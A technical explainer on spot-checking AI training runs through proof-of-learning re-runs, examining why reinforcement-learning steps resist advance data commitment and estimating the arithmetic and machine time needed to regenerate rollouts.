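# What it costs to spot-check reinforcement-learning steps when generating rollouts takes most of the compute

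## How a training run is spot-checked, and what a reinforcement-learning step contains

Spot-checking a training run lets an outside party (the "verifier") test a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The developer (the "prover") hands over a record of the run. The verifier repeats the computation for randomly chosen parts of the record and compares the results with what the developer recorded. Researchers designed the method for models that learn from a fixed body of data, and it fits reinforcement learning (RL) less well. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model generates its own training data during the run.

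A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Each training step computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights slightly to improve the model's results on a batch of text, and an optimiser uses the gradient to compute new weights. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a huge corpus. They then post-train it to follow instructions, reason and use tools, often by reinforcement learning (RL). In agentic RL, the tasks require the model to act over many turns, for instance by running code, reading the output and trying again.

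### Who checks, and what for

Suppose a developer declares that it pretrained a model on an ordinary corpus and then gave it only a short course of RL on mathematics problems, with no tools or agentic tasks, and an inspector wants to confirm this. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) describes two kinds of inspector: a government supervising companies on its own territory, and a state or international body checking that another state keeps an agreement. Shavit lists properties that such an inspector could establish, including total training compute, the content of the training data and "the fraction of steps trained via reinforcement learning". A rule could also combine properties, for example by capping a model's benchmark performance if the developer used more than a set amount of compute on RL for code generation. Shavit treats the developer as a "covert adversary",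 one that may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant.

The safety literature offers a rationale for a rule against agentic training. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes enforceable limits, modeled on emission standards, on how much agency developers may build into a system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes ways to keep an agent narrow, such as training it on a limited dataset for one task. However, when Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*, they found that only three included re-running declared workloads.

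### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, originally devised the re-run test to check whether someone who claims to own a model actually trained it. During training, this person, the prover, saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and of any optimiser state carried from one step to the next. For every step, the prover also records which data points were in the batch, a hash of them, and settings such as the learning rate. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint, so the hash binds the prover to its data without revealing them.

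The verifier then works through the record as follows.

1. It checks the starting point. Either a statistical test shows that the initial weights look freshly random, or they come from an earlier model that has a proof of its own.
2. It chooses segments, a segment being the training steps between two consecutive checkpoints. Jia and colleagues chose the segments in which the weights moved furthest; later proposals also sample at random.
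3. It loads the checkpoint *W*ₜ at the start of a segment, confirms that the data match their hashes, and carries out the *k* updates itself, arriving at weights *W*′ₜ₊ₖ.
4. It accepts the segment if the distance between *W*′ₜ₊ₖ and the recorded *W*ₜ₊ₖ is no greater than a tolerance *δ*.

The tolerance is necessary because an honest re-run does not give identical weights. Computers round arithmetic results, so the total of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which a chip adds them, and that order differs between chips and sometimes between runs on one chip. Each later step then starts from slightly different weights. Jia and colleagues measured the discrepancy on a small image classifier, as a share of the distance between two models trained independently. Repeating one step at a time gave a discrepancy of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run of 200 passes through the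 data gave about 0.96, so an honest copy ended up nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Deterministic operations reduced this only to 0.57, slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. With a checkpoint after each pass through the data, the discrepancy stayed well below that of the full run, so *δ* can be set above the honest noise and below the distance between unrelated models.

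*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) later refined the comparison by dividing the discrepancy by the average distance that the original and repeated segments moved from their common starting point, since a gap of a given size is more suspicious when the weights hardly moved. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of weights, because clipping and scaling during the update can shrink a deviation's effect on the weights. It sets the threshold for rejection by running the same honest procedure on different chips. With the training configuration unchanged, this method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest cases.

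### Shavit's training transcript

Proof-of-learning guards against an outsider who has stolen a finished model and wants to fake its training history with little compute. An inspector faces a harder opponent in the developer, who knows the true history and might use twice the compute of the original run to hide a violation. Shavit adapted the test for this case. The chips' firmware logs a hash of the weights in memory at random moments. When the inspector examines a chip, the developer must account for the logged weights with a training transcript, which contains the settings and random seeds, the training data in order and a series of checkpoints. The inspector re-runs some segments of the training to see whether the transcript is genuine, then checks whether the training it describes obeyed the rules.

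Developers would not willingly show an inspector their weights and data, so Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first supplies only hashes of the transcript and later loads the real files into the cluster. Shavit expects the running costs to grow in proportion to the developer's compute, and notes that developers would tolerate a 1% overhead far more easily than a 20% one.

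Re-running a segment shows that the recorded data lead from one recorded checkpoint to the next, but not that the developer used those data in the original run, because a patient forger might find other data that lead to the same weights. Shavit's remedy is for the developer to commit to its settings and all its batches before training starts, by logging a hash of them. The developer does not yet know what weights the run will produce, so it cannot prepare false data that lead to them.

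### One step of each kind

A pretraining step starts from text that already exists. The developer's machines take the next batch from the corpus and run it through the model in a forward pass, which gives the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A backward pass computes a gradient from the errors, and the optimiser uses it to update the weights. The verifier can repeat the step from a checkpoint, the batch and the settings.

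In an RL step the text does not exist when the step begins. The commonest recipe for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" for improving reasoning. Variants of it remain in use: according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), both RL stages of that model used one. A step runs like this:

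1. The training program draws a set of prompts, such as mathematics problems.
2. The model, with its current weights, writes a group of *n* rollouts for each prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, including any tool calls and the replies to them.
3. A checker scores every rollout. For mathematics it can be a short program that compares the final answer with the correct one.
4. The program converts the scores into advantages, which express how much better or worse each rollout did than the others in its group.
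5. The model processes the rollouts again in a forward and a backward pass, and the optimiser changes the weights so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

If *R*ᵢ is the reward of rollout *i*, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a problem has eight rollouts, two correct with a score of 1 and six wrong with a score of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation, by the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If all eight were correct or all eight were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. *RePO* (2025) points out this weakness of GRPO.

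In the same example, a single false reward changes the training signal for the whole group. If the developer recorded one of the six failures as a success, the rollouts marked correct would get 1.29 and the rest −0.77. The formula above divides by *n* when computing the standard deviation, but some software divides by *n* − 1, which changes 1.73 to 1.62, so a verifier who repeats the step needs the exact code.

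The update itself has one more ingredient. For each token, the program computes the ratio *ρ* between the probability that the weights now being trained give to the token and the probability that the weights which wrote the rollout gave to it. The training objective for that token is

min( *ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A* ),

where "clip" holds the ratio within the stated limits. With *ε* at 0.2, a token in a successful rollout stops pulling on the weights once it has become more than 20% likelier than when the model wrote it. If a cycle contains a single optimiser update, *ρ* starts at 1 and the limits have no effect. They matter when the developer makes several updates from one set of rollouts. Many variants alter this objective and leave the rest of the cycle alone. The listing in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for instance, has the same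 sequence of sampling a prompt, generating a group, scoring it and taking a gradient step.

| | Pretraining step | RL step |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the text | A corpus that predates the run | The model's own current weights |
| Work before the update | Loading a batch | Writing rollouts, running any tools, scoring |
| What the model learns from | The actual next token | The advantage of each rollout in its group |
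| What the developer can commit to before the run | All data and their order | Prompts, code, seeds and scoring rules |
| What the verifier needs | Checkpoint, batch, settings | The same, plus the rollouts or the means to regenerate them, and the rewards |

### Decoding and prefill

Step 2 of the RL cycle uses the hardware differently from the other steps because the model writes rollouts by decoding, which means generating one token at a time. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes in sequence, and the chip has to load the weights from memory again for every pass. Its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. Decoding many rollouts in parallel reduces the idle time, but the tokens within each rollout must still be generated in order.

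Once the text exists, the model can process all of its tokens in one parallel forward pass. Engineers call this prefill, because a chatbot does it to a user's message before starting to reply. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy and yields the probability that the model would have given to each token, but it cannot produce new text. An agentic rollout alternates between decoding and prefill. The model decodes a command, waits for the environment to execute it, prefills the environment's output and decodes again.

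*What Broke & Why* (2026) observes that, because of decoding, RL post-training spends most of its time generating rollouts and comparatively little on the gradient step. Developers therefore look for shortcuts, which make the recorded work harder to reproduce. Some speed up generation in ways that slightly change the model's output probabilities, although the update assumes that the rollouts came from the model in training. Others change the schedule. In the system that *RollVerify* (2026) describes, generation stops once enough rollouts have finished to fill a batch, and the unfinished ones wait. In such partial-rollout schemes, newer weights may complete a rollout that older weights began. Other systems generate and train at the same time on separate groups of chips. In each case, the transcript has to state which weights generated which tokens, and a checkpoint from the start of the step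 may not be enough to reproduce them.

Rounding noise is also harder to handle here than in pretraining. Weights vary continuously, so a small arithmetic error leaves them close to their correct values. A rollout is a sequence of discrete tokens, and if rounding changes one token, the rest of the text can come out differently. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*) think developers could control this randomness with little overhead when a model is only generating text.

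### Why advance commitment fails for RL

The developer in the example cannot hash its mathematics rollouts before the run, because the model that will generate them does not exist yet. Shavit wrote that it is "not obvious how to extend this approach" to online RL, where the model generates its data during training. Choi and colleagues worked out a detailed protocol for proving which data went into a model, but they state that it does not apply to RL, for the same reason.

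Choi and colleagues' protocol requires a training transcript to be faithful, meaning that its checkpoints really follow from its data, and unique, meaning that the developer could not find a different dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights. Synthetic data threatens uniqueness because someone who knows the current weights can construct a batch whose gradient pushes them in any chosen direction. The protocol blocks this by deriving the random seed for the initial weights and the data order from a hash of the entire dataset. Changing one bit of the data changes both, so a forger has to choose the data without knowing the weights it will update. This protection is lost in RL because the weights always come before the data, so a forger can choose the data after seeing the weights.

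They offer an extension for data that arrive in instalments, with a new seed for each. It helps little here because the prover still has the current weights when it produces each instalment of rollouts, and if all the instalments go into a single update, their order makes almost no difference.

Given a checkpoint and the recorded rollouts, a verifier can repeat the updates of an RL segment much as it would those of a pretraining segment. The exclusion of RL therefore concerns where the rollouts came from. If the developer had declared no RL at all, committing to the data in advance would give the inspector much of the assurance needed, because rollouts from a model still in training could not appear in a dataset hashed before the run. Transcripts of some other agent's work could appear there, so the inspector would have to look for them. The declared mathematics stage gives a dishonest developer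 a way to hide other RL training. It could secretly train the model on agentic tasks, then compose false mathematics rollouts whose gradients lead from one recorded checkpoint to the next and end at the secretly trained weights. Choi and colleagues cite forged transcripts for small neural networks, but nobody knows whether forgery would work for a large model if the false rollouts also had to look like that model's plausible attempts at mathematics.

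Later work has partly closed this gap. Baker and colleagues still describe a random data order as incompatible with online RL, and suggest that the verifier instead examine how the developer generated the data. They also list timing constraints that could partly replace advance commitment. The verifier can supply a fresh random number during the run and require the developer to use it as the sampling seed, so that the rollouts cannot have been generated before then. The developer can also hand over hashes of intermediate results during the run, which sets a latest possible time for the rollouts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one way to collect such evidence, by hashing and timestamping all traffic into and out of a data centre, although this would miss rollouts that never leave the building. None of these measures stops a developer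 from fabricating a rollout within the permitted interval.

The nearest thing to a working check on rollouts comes from *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a model trained by RL on rollouts from computers that the organisers did not trust. Each contributor submitted a compact record of its computation with the text, and validators could use the record to audit the text up to 100 times faster than the contributor had generated it. The organisers ran the training themselves, so they distrusted only the contributors. An inspector also has to check prompts, rewards and updates, because it does not trust the party running the training.

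Newer replay protocols for post-training mostly don't cover RL. Su and colleagues require the model's owner to publish the dataset and batch schedule before the provider begins training, which rules out data that the model generates during the run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a fine-tuning system that re-executes chosen steps and layers inside secure hardware. The same technique could confirm that an RL update follows from the recorded rollouts, but not that the rollouts are genuine. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tests a finished model for traces of particular prompts. This could help an inspector who already suspects that the developer trained on certain agentic tasks, but it doesn't show how many steps the developer spent on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates proof-of-learning and proof-of-training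 methods as "requires R&D".

For the declared mathematics stage, the inspector can have the developer commit to the prompts, code and scoring rules before the run, and to hashes of the rollouts as they are generated. The inspector must still test whether the declared weights would have produced those rollouts, either by decoding a sample of them again or by running prefill over the recorded text.

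## How much arithmetic it takes to re-run each kind of step

Re-running a step in full takes a verifier about as many arithmetic operations as it took the developer, so estimating the compute for a spot check can start with counting operations. The count depends on the size of the model and the number of tokens, not on the chip. It doesn't measure how long the work takes, and generating text can take far longer than you would expect from the count.

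### Operations per token

A language model does most of its arithmetic by multiplying numbers by its weights. In a forward pass, each weight in use contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with *N* active parameters performs about 2*N* operations per token. In mixture-of-experts models, only some of the parameters are active for each token. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a model with 501.3 billion parameters that uses 23.4 billion of them for any one token, so a forward pass takes about 47 billion operations per token.

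The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. At each layer it computes one gradient for the weights and another for the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs to compute its own gradients. Adding this 4*N* to the forward pass's 2*N* gives 6*N* operations for each token trained on. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses the same rule to measure the compute of RL runs. The optimiser adds little arithmetic because it runs once per batch, not once per token. Decoding and prefill both take 2*N* operations per token by this count, though they differ in speed.

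The rule leaves out attention, in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. This comparison uses no weights, and it takes more work as the text gets longer. In a standard dense model of width *d* (the number of values that represent each token inside the model), the weights of one layer account for about 24*d*² operations per token. Attention over a sequence of *S* tokens adds about 2*Sd* on average, an increase of *S*/(12*d*). For a hypothetical model of width 8,192, attention adds 8% at 8,192 tokens and 133% at 131,072 tokens.

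Reflection estimated that attention made up about 2% of operations in Beam's pretraining and left it out of its count. Attention can make up a much larger share in long agentic rollouts, so a verifier estimating their compute should count it separately. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) does this using the prompt and response lengths logged during training. Attention increases the compute needed to generate a token and to train on it by about the same proportion, so it hardly changes the ratios within an RL step. But it widens the gap between RL and pretraining when rollouts are longer than pretraining documents.

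The rule also assumes that the chips can store every intermediate result of the forward pass until the backward pass uses it. On long sequences these results, called activations, may not fit in memory. Developers then discard and recompute them, which adds roughly another forward pass and brings training to about 8*N* per token. Beam's pretraining did not require this, but its long-context RL recomputed all activations. A verifier with more memory per token could avoid the extra pass.

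### The baseline: spot-checking pretraining

In pretraining, re-running a given fraction of the steps takes the same fraction of the training compute. Choi and colleagues looked for tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment, and report that together the tests take 1.3% as much compute as training. The tests rely on short-lived memorisation, in which a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it and then gradually loses the advantage. If a checkpoint came from the declared data, its loss on those data (a measure of how badly it predicts them) should have fallen by more than its loss on other text.

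For each segment, the verifier samples 1% of the data points and computes their loss on the checkpoint at the end of the segment and again on the checkpoint at the start. For comparison, it computes the loss on an equal number of held-out points and on an equal number drawn from the training data as a whole. That makes four sets of forward passes. Choi and colleagues assume that a forward pass costs a third as much as training on the same point, which is the ratio of 2*N* to 6*N*. The appendix to their paper therefore gives the cost, as a share of training, as

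(2 + 1 + 1) × 0.01 × 1/3 = 0.0133.

Repeating *q* of a run's *m* segments adds *q*/*m* of the training compute. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a small language model for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, giving 18 segments. Repeating one would take 5.6% of the run's compute, more than four times as much as all the low-compute tests together. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the compute needed to repeat each segment but would take more storage.

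An inspector looking for hidden training has to re-run steps. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to a segment, the memorisation test did not detect it, because a verifier can test only the data it knows about. Re-running the segment revealed the addition, even when the extra data amounted to only 5% and came from a different source. The undeclared agentic training the inspector is looking for would be this kind of addition. RL should therefore be compared with the arithmetic needed to re-run a pretraining step, 6*N* per token, not with the 1.3%.

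### Counting an RL step

An RL step passes over the same text several times. The table gives the number of operations for each token the developer trains on. The generation factor *G* is the number of tokens generated per token trained on, which exceeds 1 if the developer discards some rollouts.

| Part of the step | Operations per trained token | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 2*N* × *G* | Always |
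| Recomputing log-probabilities | 2*N* | In many systems |
| Running a reference model | 2*N* | If the objective penalises drift from an earlier model |
| Updating the weights | 6*N* | Always |

The second row is needed because the update uses the probability that the model gave each token when it wrote the rollout. The software that generates text quickly and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. *INTELLECT-2* found the generating software's probabilities numerically unstable and recalculated them on the training machines. Developers who make only one update from each set of rollouts can omit this pass, because the update's own forward pass yields the same probabilities. The training library in *Thomson* (2026) can skip it in synchronous training, where generation and updates take turns, if the developer sets the penalty weight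 to zero.

The reference model in the third row is a frozen earlier copy of the model being trained. Some recipes penalise large differences between the two models' probabilities so that RL does not change the trained model's behaviour too much.

The sum is (8 + 2*G*)*N* operations per trained token without a reference model and (10 + 2*G*)*N* with one. The next table compares these sums, for several values of *G*, with the 6*N* operations per token of pretraining.

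| *G* | Without a reference model | Multiple of pretraining | With a reference model | Multiple of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10*N* | 1.7 | 12*N* | 2.0 |
| 2.4 | 12.8*N* | 2.1 | 14.8*N* | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16*N* | 2.7 | 18*N* | 3.0 |
| 13.5 | 35*N* | 5.8 | 37*N* | 6.2 |

Published counts for *G* = 1 are similar or a little lower, depending on which passes they include. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts only generation and the update, for a total of 8*N* operations per token. With a 7-billion-parameter model, seven rollouts averaging 2,200 tokens take 8.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per problem, a quarter of them for generation. *sGPO* (2026) also counts a reference-model pass, but no separate log-probability pass, for a total of 10*N*. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise counts generation, the reference model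 and the update.

These multiples raise the amount of compute a check takes but not the verification overhead, which is the verifier's compute divided by the run's compute. If the verifier repeats one in every hundred RL steps in full, it performs about 1% of the operations in the RL stage, whether a step takes 10*N* or 35*N* operations per trained token.

Agentic rollouts take more arithmetic than the formula gives, because the model also has to read tool output, and each new input token adds 2*N*. Software normally caches the work from earlier turns, but the cache becomes outdated when the weights change mid-rollout. When that happened, Beam's system reprocessed the whole conversation at the next turn. Although the cache covered more than 94% of input tokens, the model processed more fresh input tokens than it generated for much of the run. With equal numbers of fresh input and generated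 tokens and *G* = 1, the step would take 12*N* without a reference model, twice as much as pretraining. If tool output stays in the training sequence, the update has to process it too.

Some developers also do extra arithmetic to save time. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Beam's released draft model proposes seven tokens at a time. The main model then processes eight positions and gains 4.38 tokens on average, so it performs about 3.7*N* operations per token gained instead of 2*N*, but generation runs two to three times faster. If a developer generated its rollouts this way, the figure in the first row of the table would nearly double.

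### What raises the generation factor

Under GRPO, a group of rollouts with equal rewards gives no training signal, but it has still "consumed its full generation budget" (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026). Many developers therefore drop these groups before the update. The RL recipes in *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Limite 1B* (2026) both do this, and *Olmo 3*'s keeps sampling so that the batch stays the same size.

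The loss depends on how hard the problems are for the model. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* and attempts it *n* times, all the attempts get the same reward with probability

*p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With eight attempts at a problem that the model solves half the time, this probability is under 1%. At a success rate of 90% it is 43%, so a batch of such problems would have a *G* of about 1.8. At a success rate of 99% it is 92%, and *G* reaches 13. Problems that the model almost never solves are just as wasteful. As a model improves during training, more of its problems become too easy, so *G* can rise unless the developer adds harder ones.

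*BroRL* (2025) measured the share of samples that were useful for training. It was 41% with 16 rollouts per problem and 62% with 512, and the other samples belonged to groups with no useful signal. If discarded rollouts are about as long as the ones kept, the useful shares imply a *G* of 2.4 and 1.6, respectively.

Gholipour and colleagues also list methods that predict which problems are worth attempting. GRESO, which uses the past rewards for each problem, needed 3.35 times fewer rollouts, and MoPPS cut rollouts by 75 to 79%. If the baseline runs trained on the same number of rollouts, they must have generated at least three to five for each one they used.

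Deadlines and faults also waste rollouts. Reflection discarded rollouts that took too long, and kept a group only if enough of its rollouts had finished. In one RL run, a batch lost about 7% of its groups to a large hardware fault. Reusing old rollouts reduces the generation needed for a given amount of training, because the developer trains on the same tokens more than once. The replay method in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) generates fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO for this reason.

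A developer could pretend to apply the filter while choosing rollouts for other reasons, such as steering the weights towards a secretly trained model. To rule this out, the verifier has to test at least some of the rollouts in the discarded groups, along with their scores, so the transcript must include them.

### Testing the count on INTELLECT-2 and newer runs

INTELLECT-2, which describes a model trained on rollouts from untrusted computers, gives the ratio of inference to training compute as 4.5 in its results and about 4 in its discussion. If training means the 6*N* update and inference means 2*N* × *G*, where *G* is the number of generated tokens per trained token, the ratio equals *G*/3. *G* is then 13.5 for a ratio of 4.5 and 12 for a ratio of 4. At 13.5, the developers would have discarded about 93% of the generated tokens.

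The implied *G* is even higher if the training side includes everything the training machines did. Besides calculating log-probabilities, they recomputed activations and applied a drift penalty, which normally requires a reference model. That brings the total to 12*N* per trained token, so a ratio of 4.5 would imply a *G* of 27.

The developers did not publish how many tokens they generated or how many they trained on. They kept sampling until they had a full batch of rollouts with non-zero advantages, which they noted increased the amount of inference per step. They had also used a 7-billion-parameter model to remove problems that were too easy or too hard, so many of the remaining problems may have been easy for their 32-billion-parameter model. Both facts make a high *G* plausible. But they describe each rollout step as 4,096 samples, followed by eight updates on 512 samples each, which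 also totals 4,096. If those 4,096 samples were everything they generated, *G* was 1, and the predicted ratio is only one third. If they were the samples left after filtering, any *G* is possible. The developers may also have estimated operations from GPU time, which would overstate the arithmetic in decoding. The published details therefore neither confirm nor rule out the inferred figure of 13.5.

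Ratios for newer runs are similar, but they measure GPUs rather than operations. Beam's RL system used up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generation, or 4.5 generating GPUs per training GPU, and the ratio ranged from 3.9 to 5.4. *Olmo 3* reports about 5 times as much compute for inference as for training for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 14 times for another model, both based on GPU use. Such ratios do not require a large *G*, because a GPU performs far fewer operations per second while decoding than while training. If Beam's *G* were 2, for example, generation would involve only two thirds as many operations as the update, so with 4.5 times as many GPUs, each generating GPU would do arithmetic at about a seventh of the rate of a training GPU.

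Counts of kept and discarded rollouts are better evidence for *G* than these hardware ratios. They suggest values between about 1.6 and 5. At those values, an RL step without a reference model takes 11*N* to 18*N* operations per trained token, roughly two to three times as many as pretraining. To need six times as many operations as pretraining, a developer would have to discard more than nine tenths of what the model generates, or train on rollouts so long that attention accounts for most of the arithmetic.

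## How much machine time regenerating the rollouts takes

Generating rollouts takes a far larger share of machine time than of arithmetic. Machine time is the number of chips multiplied by how long the work occupies them, whether they are calculating or waiting. If the developer trains on every rollout, generation accounts for 2*N* of the 10*N* operations per token, or a fifth of the RL step's arithmetic, but in published measurements it takes between about half and more than nine tenths of the step's machine time. A verifier who regenerates the rollouts has to repeat much, but not all, of that machine time.

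### Why chips are slow at decoding

Decoding is slow because the chip has to reload the weights for every new token. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientRollout*, estimate the duration of a decoding pass as the slower of two processes, moving the data and doing the arithmetic:

*T* ≈ max( bytes moved / memory bandwidth, operations / arithmetic rate ).

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations and read roughly 3.35 trillion bytes per second. If each weight occupies two bytes, the chip can perform about 600 operations in the time it takes to read one weight, but each rollout needs only two operations per weight to generate a token. The chip therefore has to decode about 300 rollouts together before arithmetic, rather than memory reading, limits its speed. With 16 rollouts, it works at about 5% of its peak arithmetic rate. Mixture-of-experts models need even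 larger batches, because each token uses only some of the weights that the chip loads.

Real batches are often smaller than 300. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined RL jobs on a large production cluster, where batches commonly started at 128 rollouts per worker (one or more GPUs that hold a copy of the model). By the calculation above, a batch of that size could reach at most 43% of peak. In practice it reaches less, because the chip also has to read each rollout's own cache of earlier results.

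The batch then shrinks as rollouts finish, and their lengths vary widely. In one step of Kim and colleagues' training of Llama-3.1-8B, half the rollouts finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. For three quarters of that time, the GPUs were working on less than 1% of the rollouts.

In synchronous training, the update cannot start until the last rollout is complete, so GPUs that finish early have to wait. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, where the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout stage. Cheng and colleagues found that waiting for the slowest worker wasted about half of the GPU time in another 32-billion-parameter run. Doubling the number of GPUs made that run only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster, because the model still had to generate the longest rollouts one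 token at a time.

### Measured shares

The runs below all used GRPO and alternated between generation and training, so each phase's share of the elapsed time is also its share of the machine time. He and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Gao, Zhao and colleagues (*RollPacker*, 2025) used the open-source framework veRL. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, 2026) used Nvidia's NeMo RL.

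| Study | Model | Length limit (tokens) | Hardware | Rollout share of step time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32B | 16,000 | Not given | 91% (mathematics), 84% (code) |
| He and colleagues | 32B | 32,000 or more | Not given | Over 95% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 16,000 | 32 H800 | 72% (mathematics), 66% (code), 71% (answers graded by a model) |
| Iso and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, reasoning version | Not given | 32 GB200 | 72% |
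| Iso and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, base version | Not given | 32 GB200 | 66% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,000 | 8 A100 | 58–71%, mean 64% |

Other figures mostly fall in the same range. Cheng and colleagues put the share at 70 to 80% in production jobs. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 70% for rollouts of 16,000 tokens, although the breakdown it plots is for an 8-billion-parameter model limited to 4,000 tokens. At the low end, Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on a workload of short, production-style responses and 58% on a version with longer reasoning.

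The actual length of the rollouts explains more of the variation than the token limit does. He et al. and Gao et al. both set a limit of 16,000 tokens, yet their shares differ by almost 20 percentage points. In Gao et al.'s runs, three quarters of the responses ended within about 1,100 tokens. In one of He et al.'s runs, the mean response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps. He et al.'s model was also more than twice as large as Gao et al.'s.

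In *Libra* (2026), rollout time rose from 30 to 2,850 seconds as sequences grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, while training time rose only from 135 to 527 seconds. If those two stages made up the whole step, the rollout share rose from 18% to 84%. On *Libra*'s agentic benchmark, the average sequence grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens during a single training run, and generation gradually came to take longer than the update. A verifier who samples steps at random should therefore expect late steps to take longer to repeat than early ones.

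Scoring time also affects the rollout share. Rewards took 5% of the time in Gao and colleagues' mathematics run and 13% in the code run, where scoring meant executing programs. Training took 23% and 21%, respectively. Faster generation lowers the rollout share too. Iso and colleagues used speculative decoding to cut generation for the reasoning model from 133.6 to 87.0 seconds per step, which lowered the share from 72% to 63%.

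### Larger runs

Many large runs generate rollouts and train at the same time on separate GPUs. For these runs, the division of GPUs is a better guide to the machine time rollouts take than how long training waits for them. In an asynchronous test by Iso and colleagues, training spent only 10.4 seconds of each 75-second step waiting for rollouts, although 12 of the 16 machines were used only to generate them.

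| Run | Generation | Training | Share of GPUs generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, 501B mixture-of-experts | 8,576 GPUs | 1,920 GPUs | 82% |
| *Olmo 3*, 32B reasoning model | 20 nodes | 8 nodes | 71% |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B reasoning model | 7 nodes | 2 nodes | 78% |
| Iso and colleagues, asynchronous test | 12 nodes | 4 nodes | 75% |

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar split, with 16 GPUs for generating responses of up to 16,000 tokens and 8 for training. Beam's run was by far the largest of these, and its share ranged from 80 to 84%.

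The training GPUs for *Olmo 3* were often idle, so generation's share of the useful work was larger than its share of the GPUs. The developers estimated that inference used 5 and 14 times as much compute as training, which correspond to shares of 83% and 93%. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 models, found that generation took most of the time and energy in the RL stage.

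Rollouts can take a larger share of GPU time on agentic tasks. *PEARL* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B learned to fix software bugs, rollouts took 81.8% of the time, even with four times as many GPUs as training had. If the two stages ran in turn and we count only the GPUs in use, rollouts took 0.818 × 4 = 3.27 units of GPU time for every 0.18 units of training, or about 95% of the total.

Rollouts don't necessarily take a larger share of the step in larger models. Iso and colleagues simulated synchronous RL for a 235-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs and found that making rollouts 4.07 times faster would make the whole step 1.96 times faster. These figures imply that rollouts took about 65% of the original step, about the same share as in their 8-billion-parameter runs.

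### From rollout share to cost ratio

The rollout share, *r*, can be turned into a comparison with pretraining. Suppose that training and prefill run at 40% of a chip's peak rate and decoding at 5%. Both rates are assumptions. Suppose also that the developer trains on every rollout and uses no reference model. Dividing the operations by the rate gives the time per trained token, in units of the time one operation would take at peak:

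- updating the weights: 6*N* / 0.40 = 15*N*
- recomputing log-probabilities: 2*N* / 0.40 = 5*N*
- generating rollouts: 2*N* / 0.05 = 40*N*

The step takes 60*N*, so *r* is 40/60, or 67%. Pretraining on the same number of tokens takes 15*N*, so the RL step takes four times as long on the same hardware.

For other values of *r*, the parts of the step other than generation still take 20*N*, and they make up a fraction 1 − *r* of the total. The whole step therefore takes 20*N*/(1 − *r*), and dividing by 15*N* gives

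RL step / pretraining step ≈ 1.33 / (1 − *r*).

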